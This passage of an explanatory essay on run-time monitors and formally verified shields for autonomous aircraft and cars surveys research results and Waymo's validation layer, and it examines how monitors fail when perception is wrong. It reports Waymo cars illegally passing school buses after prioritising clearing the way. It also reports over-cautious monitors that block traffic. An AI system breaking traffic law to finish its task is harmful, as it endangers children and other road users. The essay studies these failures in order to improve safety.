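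### Several monitors for one aircraft

Collins Aerospace took a different approach to errors in perception. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft taxiing system the company built under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the aircraft steers by that estimate.

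Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. One uses GPS, another finds the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third adds up measurements from motion sensors. A selector continually switches to the monitor with the highest confidence. A separate monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps determine when the system returns to normal operation.

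A contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. Software generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both are correct.

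To test the system, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is a good demonstration that they can catch one kind of training fault, but Cofer gives no failure rates. The proofs cover the logic of the selector and the manager, but not the accuracy of the GPS signal.

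The system benefits because its monitors fail in different ways. Afternoon shadows that confuse a camera, for example, don't affect GPS. Cofer nevertheless asks whether engineers can always define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for taxiing, because GPS and a runway database show where the aircraft should be. But neither shows whether a school bus has its lights on, and a second camera-based detector would be another learned component. A radio signal from the bus would allow a much simpler monitor, but every school bus would need a transmitter.

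### A shield that misreads the lights

Suppose the toy car is waiting with no free cells ahead while the red lights flash. If perception reports the lights as off, the shield uses the wrong column of its table and permits the car to pass. The car then breaks the law even though the shield has worked as its designers proved it would. A shield that accepted the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin would also have permitted the pass there.

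One remedy is to design the shield to account for uncertainty in perception. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to replace the perception network's single estimate of the state with a set of possible states, which contains the true state with a stated probability. The shield then permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the set includes states with the lights on and states with them off, the toy car has to stay where it is.

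That probability holds only if the images seen in use resemble the calibration data. The shield itself can break this condition, because it changes the vehicle's actions and therefore which situations the vehicle encounters.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, estimate the perception error separately for each true state, which avoids that problem. They tested several shields on simulated aircraft taxiing, with error rates taken from a real perception network. A run of 20 steps could end in failure, or the aircraft could get stuck because the shield blocked every action. The table gives the results of 200 runs at each shield's safest setting:

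| What the shield takes into account | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Past observations, with one estimate of the error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Past observations, with the worst plausible error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The first shield had the fewest failures only because it stopped the aircraft in nearly every run. Even the most successful of the three completed barely half of its runs safely. However, the taxiing network is unusually unreliable. In a pole-balancing task where each observation almost identified the true state, every shield that could be run completed about 97% to 99% of runs.

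Scarbro and Mangal also prove a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for H steps:

P(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ

Here β is the required probability that a permitted action is actually safe, and γ is the probability that a safe action keeps the vehicle in the safe region for one more step. The bound holds with a chosen confidence that depends on the calibration data. In the paper's models γ is 1, and the highest β tested was 0.95. With those values, the bound guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe over 20 steps and 5% over 60.

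A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. For this formula to guarantee a 99% chance of an hour without a violation, the designers would have to show that each permitted action has at most about a 1 in 3.6 million chance of being unsafe. The true risk may be much lower than the bound, but the formula can't guarantee that it is.

### Fallbacks, rules and over-caution

A monitor also needs a safe fallback to switch to. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles can usually stop in a safe place, whereas an aeroplane has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle. Stopping is the right fallback behind a school bus but not on a railway crossing. Cruise's cars were programmed to pull over after a side impact, which was disastrous when a pedestrian was under the car. Engineers therefore have to prove that the fallback is safe in every situation where it might take over.

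The rule can be wrong even if everything else works. A shield built from the first school-bus specification would leave the same gap for oncoming cars.

A monitor can also fail by being too cautious. A car that stops whenever its perception is uncertain will block traffic, and its operator will be tempted to loosen the monitor. Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because of false alarms. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields with an adjustable limit on risk, which restrict the agent less but permit some violations by design.

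A shield can also become useless when an assumption behind it fails. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because it could explode. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

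Georgescu and colleagues' system detects the broken assumption, rewrites the specification and builds a new shield while the agent is in use. In the mine, it changed the first rule so that high water requires pumping only when there is no methane. In every test, an agent with a fixed shield that enforced both original rules failed, while the agent with the repaired shield succeeded. But the researchers measured success against the rewritten rules, so the perfect score doesn't show that the agent still met the original requirement.

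In a version of Seaquest where oxygen began to run out twice as fast as expected, the repaired shield still enforced the rule that the submarine must never run out, but dropped some goals of reaching divers. Two standard methods that limit average cost also kept the submarine from running out of oxygen, but they scored less than half as much as the agent with the repaired shield.

Suppose the designers assume that a school bus's red lights always go off eventually, and a bus breaks down with its lights on. If there is no other route, the car can't both reach its destination and obey the rule, so an automatic repair program would have to weaken one of the two requirements. A program shouldn't be allowed to weaken a traffic law. The designers could exclude that rule from repair, and the car would then wait for human help. Georgescu and colleagues also pause the agent during a repair, which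 is easy when the car is stopped behind a bus but difficult when it is traveling at 60 mph.

### Waymo's onboard validation layer

The separate validation layer in Waymo's cars is also a run-time monitor. Waymo writes that the layer checks every plan against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques.

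Both descriptions can be true if the layer has final authority to reject a plan but relies on a trained network to judge whether the plan is legal. "Hard" would then describe the layer's power to reject plans, not how often its judgements are right.

| | Formally verified shield | Waymo's validation layer, from its public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A formal specification that outsiders can inspect, if published | Physical limits and traffic laws, without a list |
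| Evidence that the check works | A proof, under stated assumptions | No published proof or error rate |
| Information about the road | Assumed correct, or correct with a stated probability | At least partly from the same foundation model as the driver |
| Response to a rejected plan | An action that the proof covers | Not described |

Where the validation layer gets its information matters most in the school bus case. Waymo writes that its foundation model's representations of objects and roads make onboard validation possible, and that the model also produces signals for checking trajectories. If that model fails to detect the flashing lights, the driver may propose an illegal pass and the validation layer may approve it. Waymo calls the layer independent, and it may have other sources of information, but the company has not described any.

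A shield with the school-bus rule and correct perception would have prevented Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses in the autumn of 2025. If the validation layer was already running in those cars, it must have lacked the rule, received wrong information or evaluated the plan incorrectly, and Waymo hasn't explained which.

One can reasonably argue for a learned checker, because nobody has a verified shield for city driving and engineers can't write a complete formula for obeying a police officer's hand signals. A checker that caught 99% of illegal plans would prevent many violations. But the evidence for it would have to be statistical, covering how often it rejects legal plans, how often it accepts illegal ones, and whether its mistakes coincide with the driver's. Waymo could measure all three in its simulator but hasn't published any of them.

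Waymo could also add a small verified check for the few rules simple enough to allow one. For example, once the perception system detects flashing lights on a stopped school bus, the check could reject every plan that moves past the bus until the system detects that the lights are off. This would have stopped the cars that drove on in 2025 because they gave too much priority to clearing the way, provided they had detected the lights.
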